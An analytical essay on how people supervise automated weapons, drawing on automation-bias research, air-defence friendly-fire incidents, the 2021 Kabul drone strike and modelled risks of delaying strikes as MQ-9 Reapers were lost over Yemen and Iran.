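People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps, and asked them to report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. The drop in brain activity during Cummings's simulated drive is consistent with this result. A supervisor waiting for a weapon to make a mistake has a similar task, though fear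 of an attack may keep a real crew more alert than Mackworth's subjects were.

When something appears, the machine has often labelled it already. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested it in 2024 with a simulated drone strike. Participants saw a series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, each for less than a second. They then had to identify one of the pictures as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire. After seeing a robot's assessment, they could change their answers.

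The robot's answers were random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. Participants still reversed their own answers in most cases where the robot's answer differed. This lowered their accuracy from about 70% on their first answers to about half on their final ones, little better than guessing.

The participants were not soldiers, and a real targeting system is far more accurate than chance, so relying on one can be sensible. The experiment also had no slower version for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from haste. It still suggests that a person who has barely seen the target will defer to a machine that sounds confident, even after a warning.

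Also in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a much larger study in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them trust a weapon more without making them better at catching its errors.

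### The Tornado over Kuwait

The Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, defended troops against ballistic missiles during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Late on 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing the pilot and the navigator.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the information available to the battery's crew. As the Tornado began its descent, the radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile. The crew had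 about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

They sat close to their own radar, so link delay played no meaningful part. Their difficulty was that they had few ways to check what the symbol meant:

- The encrypted IFF mode worked on the battery's side, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Its crew didn't know, because the cockpit gave no warning of some power failures.
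- Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The British board of inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power could presumably not have answered in either mode.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. With that picture, the board thought, they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

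The software's criteria added to the problem because they were very broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, so a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The crew could also have checked the classification by waiting. The Ministry of Defence concludes that if they had, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Waiting would also have been the worst choice if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

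The American investigation was less critical of the system. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the mistake to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement without negligence. The British board counted that transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the training. Both accounts can be true, because if a crew kills two allies while following the rules, the people who wrote those rules bear some responsibility.

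### Two batteries that agreed

Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

This time the operators were in touch with each other. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the summary that Central Command released. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it and the unit it was protecting. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre then ordered two launches.

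The summary does not explain how trained people mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile, or give the time they had. It does describe a check that failed. The batteries' agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed, because their judgments were not independent. If two observers each make a certain mistake once in 1,000 cases for unrelated reasons, both will make it together once in a million cases. If they use the same software and criteria, they may both make it once in 1,000.

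A communications link improves a decision only if the person at the other end knows something different. In the Tornado case, the crew had too little contact with others, and better contact would probably have helped them. In the F/A-18 case, the error spread through such contact.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both incidents. The Patriots had done well at their main task, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during those 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

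Such a ratio makes alarms from even excellent software unreliable. If, for illustration, the software mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it gives about four false alarms beside nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms are wrong. At one sortie in 1,000, there are 41 false alarms, and more than four alarms in five are wrong. An operator who knows that this software is "99.9% accurate" would have good reason to trust its alarms, even though most of them would be false. In the actual war, two of the Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

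According to the Defense Science Board, the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war that took place. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had also performed badly in many exercises, and the board's task force was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions, with new software, displays and training to support this.

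### From controllers to supervisors

The political scientists Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, see the Patriot cases as part of a longer history. They examined 28 air-defence systems and several incidents in which such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They argue that engineers automated more and more tasks over the decades, and operators moved from active control to passive supervision.

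The supervisor's task is in some ways harder than the operator's, though it looks smaller. An operator who finds and classifies a target comes to understand it in the process. A supervisor sees a symbol the software has already assigned and must judge whether it is wrong, often in less time than it would take to classify the target by hand. The supervisor also has to know how the software tends to fail and have enough practice to recognise a failure.

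The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which operators make the critical decisions about firing, and an automatic mode, in which it can fire without further human action once an operator has declared it ready. Bode and Watts cite John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with long experience of the Patriot, who says operators can influence the automatic process at only a few points. He also says the Army became so confident in automation that it cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. A 22-year-old second lieutenant who had just finished training made the decision about the Tornado.

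Bode and Watts want the law to require anyone who controls a weapon to understand how it selects targets and where it goes wrong, to understand the situation, and to be able to question the weapon's decisions. The Patriot crew that shot down an RAF Tornado in 2003 fell short on all three, because they had little training in false alarms, no wider picture of the airspace, and only a minute to decide.

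They also write that Patriot operators have only a few seconds to use their veto, which is hard to reconcile with the British figure of about a minute. The shorter figure describes the automatic mode in general, while the longer one comes from an inquiry into a particular engagement and is better evidence for that case. The Ministry of Defence also states that the crew launched the missile. If so, the Tornado was lost because people acted on the machine's mistake, not because the machine fired while somebody watched, and requiring human approval may not be enough to prevent such losses.

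The other incidents fit the argument less well. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had about four minutes between the airliner appearing on the ship's radar at 10:47 and the decision to fire at 10:51. Their Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the captain was told that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might, and nobody senior checked the display. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had the same radar data and did not fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter.

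Too much trust in automation cannot explain that mistake, because the crew would have done better to trust the system. Automation did contribute in a small way, because the system had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, without the captain realising it. The crew were also in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time. Bode and Watts blame the complicated relationship between people and machine. That explanation is reasonable, but it is so broad that it would fit almost any accident.

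In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 missile system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran and killed 176 people. Its operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. The plane's height, its speed and the civilian air corridor it was using all indicated that it was an airliner. According to the Iranian commander responsible, the operator tried to get permission from his superiors but couldn't reach them, because of jamming or heavy traffic on the network, and fired without permission. The commander had an interest in blaming circumstances, and it isn't known for certain whether the system was in manual or automatic mode.

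The time available in these cases ranged from ten seconds to four minutes, and the deadliest mistake happened in the case with the most time. People investigated these cases because they were failures. They don't show how often supervisors caught an error in time, because an attack that someone stops rarely leads to a public inquiry. Researchers have documented the move to passive supervision well, but not its effect on the overall number of errors.

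### An order that nobody gave

A recent case suggests that new equipment has not removed the difficulty. In December 2024, the crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American Super Hornets in the Red Sea after mistaking a jet for an anti-ship missile. The Houthis in Yemen had launched dozens of such missiles at the Navy in the preceding months. One jet was lost after its crew ejected, and the other missile narrowly missed. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Navy investigators found that the captain had low situational awareness and that his team in the command centre could not help him regain it. They called the incident preventable. Task & Purpose reports that they thought physiological and psychological factors may have made it harder for the sailors on watch to understand what was happening.

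The radio warning "Stop shooting at us" was correct and reached people with the authority to act. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the investigators' finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The Gettysburg launched both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the first jet. But the ship had also tracked a third jet as a target, and no order to stop protected that jet for the rest of those five minutes.

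### When there is no time to approve each shot

Defenders of automatic fire reply that a person cannot approve every shot in a saturation attack, in which so many missiles or drones arrive together that they overwhelm the defence. Slow approval then leads to the deaths of the people the weapon was meant to protect.

The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects warships at close range, is the standard example of a weapon that leaves a supervisor little time to intervene. Watts writes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the British Parliament in 2023, that it can reportedly track up to six targets at once. In automatic mode it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers its last 3 km in 10 s. If six arrived together, an operator who had to approve each engagement separately would have less than 2 s per missile,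 even if the gun needed no time to fire.

Ukraine's Octopus, a more recent case, is an interceptor drone that finds and destroys Russian drones in the air. According to The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Human vs. Machine*, it doesn't require a person to approve each interception, and requiring approval could lead to more civilian and military deaths in a mass attack. The article gives no test results for the Octopus and doesn't describe what its supervisors can see or stop. Readers would need those details to judge how well people control the Octopus, though the article's argument about time doesn't depend on them.

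The argument combines two problems that have different solutions. The first is the number of targets. If 30 drones arrive over two minutes and an operator needs 10 s to judge each, one operator can deal with only 12. The army can solve this problem by adding operators, since three could deal with 36 if the system shares out the targets sensibly. The second problem is speed. Extra operators don't help when a single missile leaves only 2 s for a decision that takes 10 s.

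In an example from The Cipher Brief, the main concern is the volume of targets. Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that searches drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still check the targets, and the article raises the concern that exhausted staff will approve whatever the software finds. At two minutes a target, the checking takes 400 hours a week, or about ten full-time staff. At 20 minutes, it takes a hundred. That is a lot for an army short of soldiers, but an attack on a parked vehicle doesn't need approval in a fraction of a second. Staffing and the number of targets the army chooses to pursue limit the time for each check.

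The argument against waiting for a supervisor is much stronger for incoming missiles, and the Defense Science Board accepted that heavy attacks would need largely automatic operation. It also expected future wars to involve missile and air defence at the same time, which makes it more likely that crews will fire on friendly aircraft or fail to stop a missile. After the Patriot shot down friendly aircraft, its crews had to get specific authorisation from an Air Force controller before firing. According to Bode and Watts, Hawley said that this took the Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for the request.

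A single rule for every situation will therefore be wrong in some of them. Automatic fire is easiest to justify when attacks are dense, the targets look unlike anything friendly and few other aircraft are nearby. American policy makes special allowance for supervised systems that defend against dense attacks. In Iraq in 2003, attacks were sparse, with nine threatening missiles in a month, and many allied aircraft were flying. People can judge such conditions over minutes or hours, before anyone sees a particular missile. A commander therefore has far more time to decide when to switch automatic mode on, and when to switch it off for returning aircraft, than to veto a particular shot. Leaving automatic mode on all day because an attack might come loses most of that benefit.

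### How many platforms one person can supervise

A supervisor in charge of several platforms has less time for each. Robotics researchers estimate the maximum number, which they call fan-out, from two quantities. Neglect time *N* is how long a platform can safely be left alone, and interaction time *A* is how long the operator needs to deal with it:

fan-out = *N* ÷ *A* + 1

If a platform can be left alone for *N* seconds and each interaction takes *A* seconds, the operator can attend to *N* ÷ *A* other platforms before returning to the first. Including the first platform gives an estimated total of *N* ÷ *A* + 1. For drones that can be left alone for 60 s and need 20 s per interaction, the estimate is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4 drones.

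Cummings and P. J. Mitchell pointed out in 2008 that this leaves out waiting. A drone may need help while the operator is busy with another one. The operator needs time to remember what this drone was doing, and may not notice at first that it needs anything. If these waits add up to *D* seconds per interaction, the estimate becomes

fan-out = *N* ÷ (*A* + *D*) + 1

With 20 s of waiting, the same operator can manage 60 ÷ 40 + 1 = 2.5 drones, which in practice means two.

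In the simulations of uncrewed aircraft, including waiting times lowered the estimate by up to 67%, and the largest share came from operators losing track of the situation. In a highly automated arrangement, the software acted unless the operator objected. This should have removed most of the queues, but the estimate still fell by 36% because operators took time to notice that something needed their attention. This is the most important result for a human on the loop, whose job is to notice when to intervene.

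Even the corrected formula overestimates how many armed platforms one operator can supervise, because it describes routine work. At the original estimate of four drones, the operator is always busy and spends a quarter of the time on each. If a child walks up to a target at a random moment, there is a 75% chance that the operator is looking at another drone. An alarm could alert the operator, but the software would first have to recognise the problem, and the operator would then need part of the 7 s to understand the scene.

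An operator could safely monitor ten drones flying to a distant area and still be unable to supervise two attacks at once. A sensible limit would depend on how many attacks can reach their final seconds at the same time, which a manufacturer's figure for drones per operator doesn't measure.

### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a Hellfire missile at a Toyota Corolla in Kabul. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and the military expected another attack. Its personnel had followed the car for about eight hours and believed it was carrying explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation and had been carrying containers of water. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children, as he arrived home.

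The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, presented his findings that November. The full report is classified, so the public has only his summary and his answers to reporters. He found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, together with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the habit of fitting new information to what one already believes.

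He also said that the drone video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the strike. In his view, the child was not at all obvious in real time, and viewers would have seen a child only if they were looking for one. Analysts who review a recording afterwards know what to look for and can pause it, so hindsight makes the crew's task look easier than it was.

Two minutes is long compared with the other times discussed in this section. Even with a round-trip delay of 2 s and several more seconds for the weapon to respond, the crew had well over a minute and a half to notice the child and call off the attack. Removing the link delay would have lengthened that window by less than 2%. The people watching had spent the day following a man they took for a bomber, and everything he did seemed to confirm that belief. One of Said's recommendations was to have someone present to challenge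 such a belief before a strike.

A second piece of information seems to have come too late to use. CNN reported in September 2021, citing unnamed sources, that the CIA had warned that civilians were probably in the area and that children might be inside the car. The warning came after the military had launched the missile and only seconds before it hit. A few seconds can be enough to steer a laser-guided missile away, but that time is lost if the warning first has to pass from one agency to another.

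## Exposure to air defence and the cost of waiting

The drone that followed Zemari Ahmadi's car around Kabul for eight hours was in little danger from the ground, so its crew could keep watching for as long as the fuel lasted. American crews have also flown Reapers over Yemen and Iran, within reach of air defences that could shoot them down. Each extra minute a crew takes to check a target there gives the defenders more time to find the drone and fire at it.

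### From detection to destruction

To bring down a drone, defenders have to detect it, track it closely enough to aim, fire, hit it and damage it so badly that it can't fly on. The drone survives if they fail at any step. The chance of losing it in one encounter is therefore the product of five chances, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded. With invented figures for the five steps, in that order:

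0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15

Halving any one of the five factors halves the result. Engineers can shape an aircraft to be harder to detect by radar, or fit decoys that draw missiles away. Commanders can send other aircraft to destroy the launchers beforehand, which lowers the chance that anyone fires.

The US Air Force has considered phasing out the Reaper as too slow and too visible for defences like China's, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9s Over Iran*. Iran and the Houthis have missile systems that find aircraft with cameras and heat sensors. Unlike radar, these sensors don't send out radio waves that a receiver on the aircraft can detect, so the crew may get no warning. When a warning does come, the delay on the satellite link leaves the crew less time to act on it.

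General Atomics sells protective pods for the Reaper that can carry flares against heat-seeking missiles, metal strips that confuse radar, and jammers. Houston Cantwell, a retired Air Force brigadier general who commanded Reaper crews, says in Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force’s Reaper fleet* that nobody had thought such protection worth the investment until now. Going without it was reasonable over Afghanistan, where little could reach the drones.

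### The price of another minute

A Reaper may circle for most of a day, so the risk of a single encounter has to become a risk per minute. If encounters like the one above happen at random, once every 7.5 minutes on average, the risk is 0.15 ÷ 7.5 = 0.02 per minute. Call this risk *r*, which here has nothing to do with the weapon's response time. If it stays constant, the chance that the drone survives *t* minutes is

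*S*(*t*) = exp(−*rt*)

where exp(−*rt*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*rt*. At 0.02 per minute, the drone has an 82% chance of surviving 10 minutes and a 67% chance of surviving 20. Time already spent makes no difference in this model: a drone that has been there for an hour faces the same risk in the next minute as one that has just arrived.

The table shows the chance of losing a drone, still flying now, during a further wait.

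| Further wait | Loss at 0.002 per minute | Loss at 0.02 per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 minutes | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| 10 minutes | 2.0% | 18.1% |
| 30 minutes | 5.8% | 45.1% |

Suppose 100 crews each wait three more minutes to confirm that the men beside a truck are soldiers. At the higher risk, about six crews would lose their drones. If five crews also learned during the wait that they had the wrong target, about 1.2 drones would be lost for each mistaken attack avoided, or $35 million at $30 million a drone. Whether to accept that loss is a moral and legal question. At the lower risk, the loss would be about a tenth as large.

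### Where the formula fails

In practice, risk varies from place to place. A drone that spends nine minutes over empty desert at a loss rate of 0.001 per minute and one minute beside a missile battery at 0.2 per minute has an 81% chance of surviving. That is almost the same as for ten minutes at a constant 0.02, but the risk of waiting now depends on where the drone is. Three more minutes carry a 0.3% chance of losing it over the desert and a 45% chance beside the battery. A crew that knows only the average rate can't tell which of these risks it faces. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that Reaper losses cluster around Iran's known air defence hubs, which is the pattern to expect if location matters this much.

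Risk also changes over time. It falls when other aircraft destroy a battery or crews learn where launchers tend to be, and it rises when a hidden launcher moves in or defenders learn how the drones fly. A more general formula adds up the risk of each minute separately, but it requires knowing the risk at every point of the flight, which nobody in a control station does. A commander can therefore badly overestimate or underestimate the danger, and a decision to hurry based on that estimate can also be badly wrong.

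### Seven Reapers over Yemen

On 15 March 2025, the United States began an expanded air campaign against the Houthis. Baldor (2025) reports in *Trump administration strikes on Houthi rebels have cost $200 million* that the Houthis shot down seven Reapers in less than six weeks. A defence official dated the losses to 31 March and 3, 9, 13, 18, 19 and 22 April. Another said that hostile fire was the likely cause but that investigations were still under way.

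Three of the losses fell in the last week, which defence officials took as a sign that Houthi targeting had improved. It may have, but the timing alone is weak evidence. If seven losses fell at random over 40 days, about one week in eight would contain three or more. The United States had also stepped up its strikes, so the drones may have been in danger more often. Current and former officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that missiles with passive heat sensors had been particularly effective against Reapers in Yemen, which helps explain the losses better than their timing does.

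Counts over longer periods are higher. In Small Wars Journal's *Are Expensive Droned Numbered?* (2026), Sergio Miller, a retired British intelligence officer, puts the total at 27 since 2016, but his figure includes the older and smaller MQ-1.

### The count over Iran

The war with Iran, which the US called Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. By 9 March, CBS News was reporting that 11 Reapers had been lost. Two days later, people familiar with the operations told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Iran had downed about ten. DroneXL reports 16 losses by late March and 24 by 20 April. A Congressional Research Service report, covered by Stars and Stripes (2026) on 20 May, also put the total at 24. The same day, sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Chief* put it at nearly 30.

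The largest well-sourced figure, from August, is at least 45 Reapers lost. *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones*, a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, attributes it to three officials. Before the war, the fleet was about 185, with 165 in the Air Force and 20 in the Marine Corps, not counting the intelligence agencies' Reapers. The Marines had lost none, so if the Air Force flew all 45, it had lost 27% of its fleet.

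Later figures are weaker. Vzglyad, a Russian newspaper, cites a count by the defence news site TWZ of at least 47 up to 18 September. In early November, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Iran bắn nổ UAV 30 triệu USD của Mỹ ở Hormuz*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed their 55th Reaper, with no American comment. A further Iranian claim, from 21 November, appears in *IRGC Shoots Down US MQ-9 Drone Over Strait of Hormuz* (2026), in which Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, passed on a report by Iranian state television. Iran has an obvious reason to overstate its count, and American silence doesn't confirm the claims, since the United States has an equally obvious reason to stay quiet.

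### Why the counts differ

Some of the differences come from the dates. A count of 24 in April and one of 45 in August can both be right.

Counts of lost Reapers also differ in which losses they include. A fourth official told The Washington Post that some of the 45 crashed after the communications link with their operators failed, but did not say how many. Iranian strikes also destroyed Reapers on the ground. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The UAV-Enabled Anti-Air Defense Campaign in the Third Gulf War* describes one hit by a ballistic missile in a hangar in Jordan. All of these are war losses, but an estimate of the risk of waiting over a target should include only the aircraft that Iran shot down in flight.

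Several of the counts also depend on one another. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists 45 Reapers among 81 aircraft lost or damaged. It took the Reaper count from an article of 13 August, so that count does not cover losses after mid-August. Scanlon (2026), in *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles*, notes that the total for all aircraft was 42 in May. Reapers account for 21 of the 39 aircraft added since then.

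The Pentagon's inspector general published a separate report in September, and An ninh Thủ đô gives its figure as 30 Reapers up to 30 June. Sputnik's *US Lost Over 50 Aircraft, Helicopters, UAVs During Operation Against Iran* (2026) says the same report lists more than 30 large drones destroyed or damaged, which is consistent with the first figure if it includes other types of drone. But according to Scripps News' *US has lost or sustained damage to 81 aircraft*, the inspector general took some of his numbers from earlier Congressional Research Service reports, so the official counts are not independent of each other.

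The size of the fleet is uncertain too. In May, Lieutenant General David Tabor told the Senate that the Air Force had about 135 Reapers left. That is 30 fewer than a starting figure of 165, in line with the losses reported then. But Air & Space Forces Magazine cites official figures of 182 for the active force and the Air National Guard at the end of 2025, which would mean 47 fewer. Retired aircraft may explain the gap. Defence Industry Europe compares the 135 with an operational minimum of 189. Both starting figures are below that minimum, so the Air Force was already short of Reapers before the war, and combat made the shortage worse.

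### A rough estimate of the risk

People familiar with the operations told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at the height of the air war, Reapers flew around a dozen orbits, or continuous patrols, over Iran at once. At that rate, they would have flown about 12,000 hours in six weeks (12 orbits × 24 hours × 42 days). The United States lost 24 Reapers, or about one for every 500 hours.

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The figure of a dozen orbits is from the busiest period, some of the 24 drones may not have been shot down, and the count extends slightly past the ceasefire in early April. Still, the estimated average risk is about 0.00003 per minute, about 600 times lower than the 0.02 in the worked example. At 0.02, with a dozen drones in the air, one would have been lost about every four minutes and the whole pre-war fleet in about 13 hours.

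At the average risk, waiting ten more minutes over a target carries about a 1 in 3,000 chance of losing the drone. For a $30 million aircraft, that is an expected cost of about $10,000, a trivial price for avoiding an attack on the wrong people. The risk is far higher near a working missile battery, and exposure is a serious argument against a second look only in such places.

### Too vulnerable, or the most valuable aircraft of the war?

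Miller thinks the golden age of expensive drones is over. He says it lasted because they mostly flew against enemies with little or no air defence. He counts more than 70 MQ-1s and MQ-9s lost to the Houthis and Iran, even though their defences were also limited. The Turkish TB2 did well against Russian forces at the start of the invasion of Ukraine, but by the summer it had stopped flying there, after 26 losses. Ukrainian reconnaissance drones that once flew a few hundred hours began to last only one or two flights. He recommends large numbers of cheap drones for defended airspace and a smaller number of expensive ones for places where the enemy can't shoot at them.

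General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Congress in May that the Reaper was perhaps the war's "most valuable player". He said no other aircraft came close to its number of strikes on Iran, but he declined to give the number. American forces hit about 13,000 targets in the six weeks of heavy fighting, including more than 4,000 "dynamic" targets that appeared during the operation, such as mobile missile launchers. The number of those that Reapers hit is not public, so the claim that they hit a large share depends on Wilsbach's statement. He had the data, but he was also defending his service's record before the committee that helps set its budget.

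Reapers carry no crew, so no crew member died in the air. After Iran shot down a crewed F-15E in April, the President said that the rescue involved 68 fighters, 48 tankers, 13 rescue aircraft and four bombers. During the operation, American forces destroyed four small helicopters and two MC-130J transport aircraft of their own. The transports were worth over $100 million each, so the two together cost more than six Reapers at $30 million each. Cantwell told Task & Purpose that he would much rather lose "robot planes" than send about 100 aircraft to fetch one pilot. However, the people who service Reapers at bases in the region are still within range of Iranian missiles.

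The dispute partly depends on a missing figure. Cantwell asked in Air & Space Forces Magazine how often Reapers circled within range of Iranian missiles compared with crewed aircraft. If Reapers spent ten times as long there, ten times the losses would mean equal risk per hour. Without those hours, we can't conclude from the loss of 45 Reapers and a handful of crewed jets that the Reaper is easier to shoot down, although this is likely because it is slow and easy to see.

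The Air Force wants to buy more Reapers, even though General Atomics has fewer than ten new or company-owned MQ-9As to sell. It is also speeding up work on a successor, the Massed Modular Aircraft. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper*, Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi calls the rate of losses "concerning" and plans at least 180 of the new drones at about $10 million each. To reach that price, the Air Force will give up some performance and survivability.

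The $10 million excludes sensors and weapons, whereas the commonly quoted $30 million to $50 million for a Reaper includes them. The last Reaper airframes cost about $16 million, so the saving is much smaller than it first appears.

### How far other forces cleared the way

Nearly every type of American fighter and bomber took part in the campaign alongside the Reapers, and Israel was also striking Iran. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, concludes that the Reapers, though large and slow, could operate deep inside Iran because the US Air Force had local air superiority.

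The drones also helped to create that superiority. The institute examined more than 35 videos released by US Central Command, which runs the campaign. In them, drones help to destroy anti-aircraft guns, at least three radars, several older missile systems and what are probably launchers of the Khordad-15, the most modern Iranian system shown. Often the drone marked the target with a laser while another weapon did the damage. Central Command chose which videos to release and probably left out failures, so the videos show that such attacks happened but not how often they worked.

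When reports put losses at up to 11 drones, the institute wrote that the exchange of drones for Iranian missile systems still favoured the United States. It did not publish the calculations behind that judgement, which would need revising now that the count is four times higher.

Losses mounted at a rate consistent with successful suppression. The figures below are based on the dates of the reports, so each loss may have happened somewhat earlier.

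| Period in 2026 | Reapers added to the count | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February to 9 March | 11 | 8.6 |
| 9 March to 20 April | 13 | 2.2 |
| 20 April to 13 August | 21 | 1.3 |

The drop after the first nine days may have come from Iran having fewer working launchers, and crews may also have learned to avoid the most dangerous areas. After the ceasefire in April there was less fighting, and much of the flying moved to the Strait of Hormuz, so we can infer little about the risk per hour from the last row. Losses still continued, so months of bombing had not removed the threat.

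The Air & Space Forces Magazine commentary *Iran War Highlights the Value of Unmanned Aircraft* says that Reapers were reportedly among the first aircraft over Iran. If so, they flew before most of the suppression of air defences had taken effect, which counts against the view that other aircraft cleared the sky first. The heavy losses of the first nine days are consistent with such early flights.

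The record is therefore evidence only that a slow drone can do a lot of work over a country where a much stronger air force is destroying the air defences, if the drone's owner accepts regular losses. It does not show that the Reaper could survive against China, or over Ukraine, where neither side controls the air.

### Does an empty cockpit make a crew more patient?

Supporters of uncrewed aircraft sometimes argue that operators can hold fire longer because they aren't in danger. The argument is partly persuasive. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought a missile was coming straight at them, and waiting could have killed them, whereas a Reaper crew in Nevada that waits too long loses an aircraft.

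The evidence for the argument is weaker than it looks because it concerns patience in searching for a target. The Air & Space Forces Magazine commentary says that crews working in shifts can stay over an area for hours until a target appears. Oversight needs patience after that point, when a crew could fire but takes more time to check. A crew can wait six hours for a launcher to leave its tunnel and then fire within seconds. Over Kabul, the people watching had eight hours with no danger to the drone and still attacked the wrong man.

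Even when the crew is out of danger, there are other reasons to hurry. A mobile launcher may fire or drive back into hiding, and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces had "immediately addressed" the dynamic targets. Sometimes another person's life is at stake, as when Iran shot down the F-15E and Reapers protected its weapons officer on the ground by striking military-aged Iranian men who came within three kilometres and whom the crews believed to be a threat.

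Walking three kilometres takes over half an hour, while driving that distance at 50 km/h takes less than four minutes. A crew watching men on foot would usually have had time to see whether they were searching for the airman or walking home, which is hard to tell from their age and sex. A crew watching a car had far less time. In both cases the danger to the airman limited how long the crew could wait, and their own safety in the control station gave them no extra time.

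### Do expected losses push crews to fire early?

The opposite claim is that a crew who may lose the drone at any moment will shoot while they still can. A simple model shows when they would have a reason to. Let *q* be the chance that the target is wrong, *h* the harm of a mistaken attack, *v* the value of a correct one, *d* the cost of losing the drone and *L* the chance of losing it during the wait. Assume that the wait settles all doubt and that the target stays where it is. Firing now is worth

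(1 − *q*)*v* − *qh*

on average, and waiting is worth

(1 − *L*)(1 − *q*)*v* − *Ld*

because a lost drone can no longer attack. Waiting is therefore better when

*qh* > *L* × [(1 − *q*)*v* + *d*]

The left side is the expected harm that the wait prevents, and the right side is the expected loss of the drone and of its chance to attack. With *q* at 5% and a three-minute wait at a loss rate of 0.02 per minute, *L* is 5.8%, and waiting is better only if *h* is more than about 1.1*v* + 1.2*d*. At the average risk over Iran, waiting is better even if *h* is only 0.2% of *v* + *d*. A commander who gives any weight to civilian lives would then wait, unless the target was about to escape.

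The inequality describes an incentive, not a legal test. A military that gives little weight to *h* will find reasons to fire in either case.

A cheaper drone weakens the incentive less than you would expect from its price, because it lowers *d* but not the value of the chance to attack. If the drone is also easier to shoot down, *L* rises, and *L* multiplies both terms. Suppose the successor's airframe costs $10 million against the Reaper's $16 million. If it is 60% more likely to be shot down during a wait, the expected cost in aircraft is the same, and the expected loss of targets is 60% higher.

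It is not known whether crews behave as the model predicts. The heavy losses and officials' worry about them are well documented, but the claim that they lead to hasty attacks is an inference. Crews might just as plausibly leave a dangerous area without firing. To find out, researchers would need the time from identification to firing and the number of attacks that crews called off, for missions at different levels of threat. The US military has declined to give a detailed breakdown of its flights in the Iran war, and Central Command will not discuss the Reapers' specific roles.

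The shortage of aircraft may matter more than their price. Production of the MQ-9A has ended and fewer than ten are on sale, so a commander who loses one can't easily replace it, which makes *d* larger than the purchase price. That should make commanders more careful about where they send Reapers. It could also make them less willing to give a crew another ten minutes, though no public evidence shows that it has.

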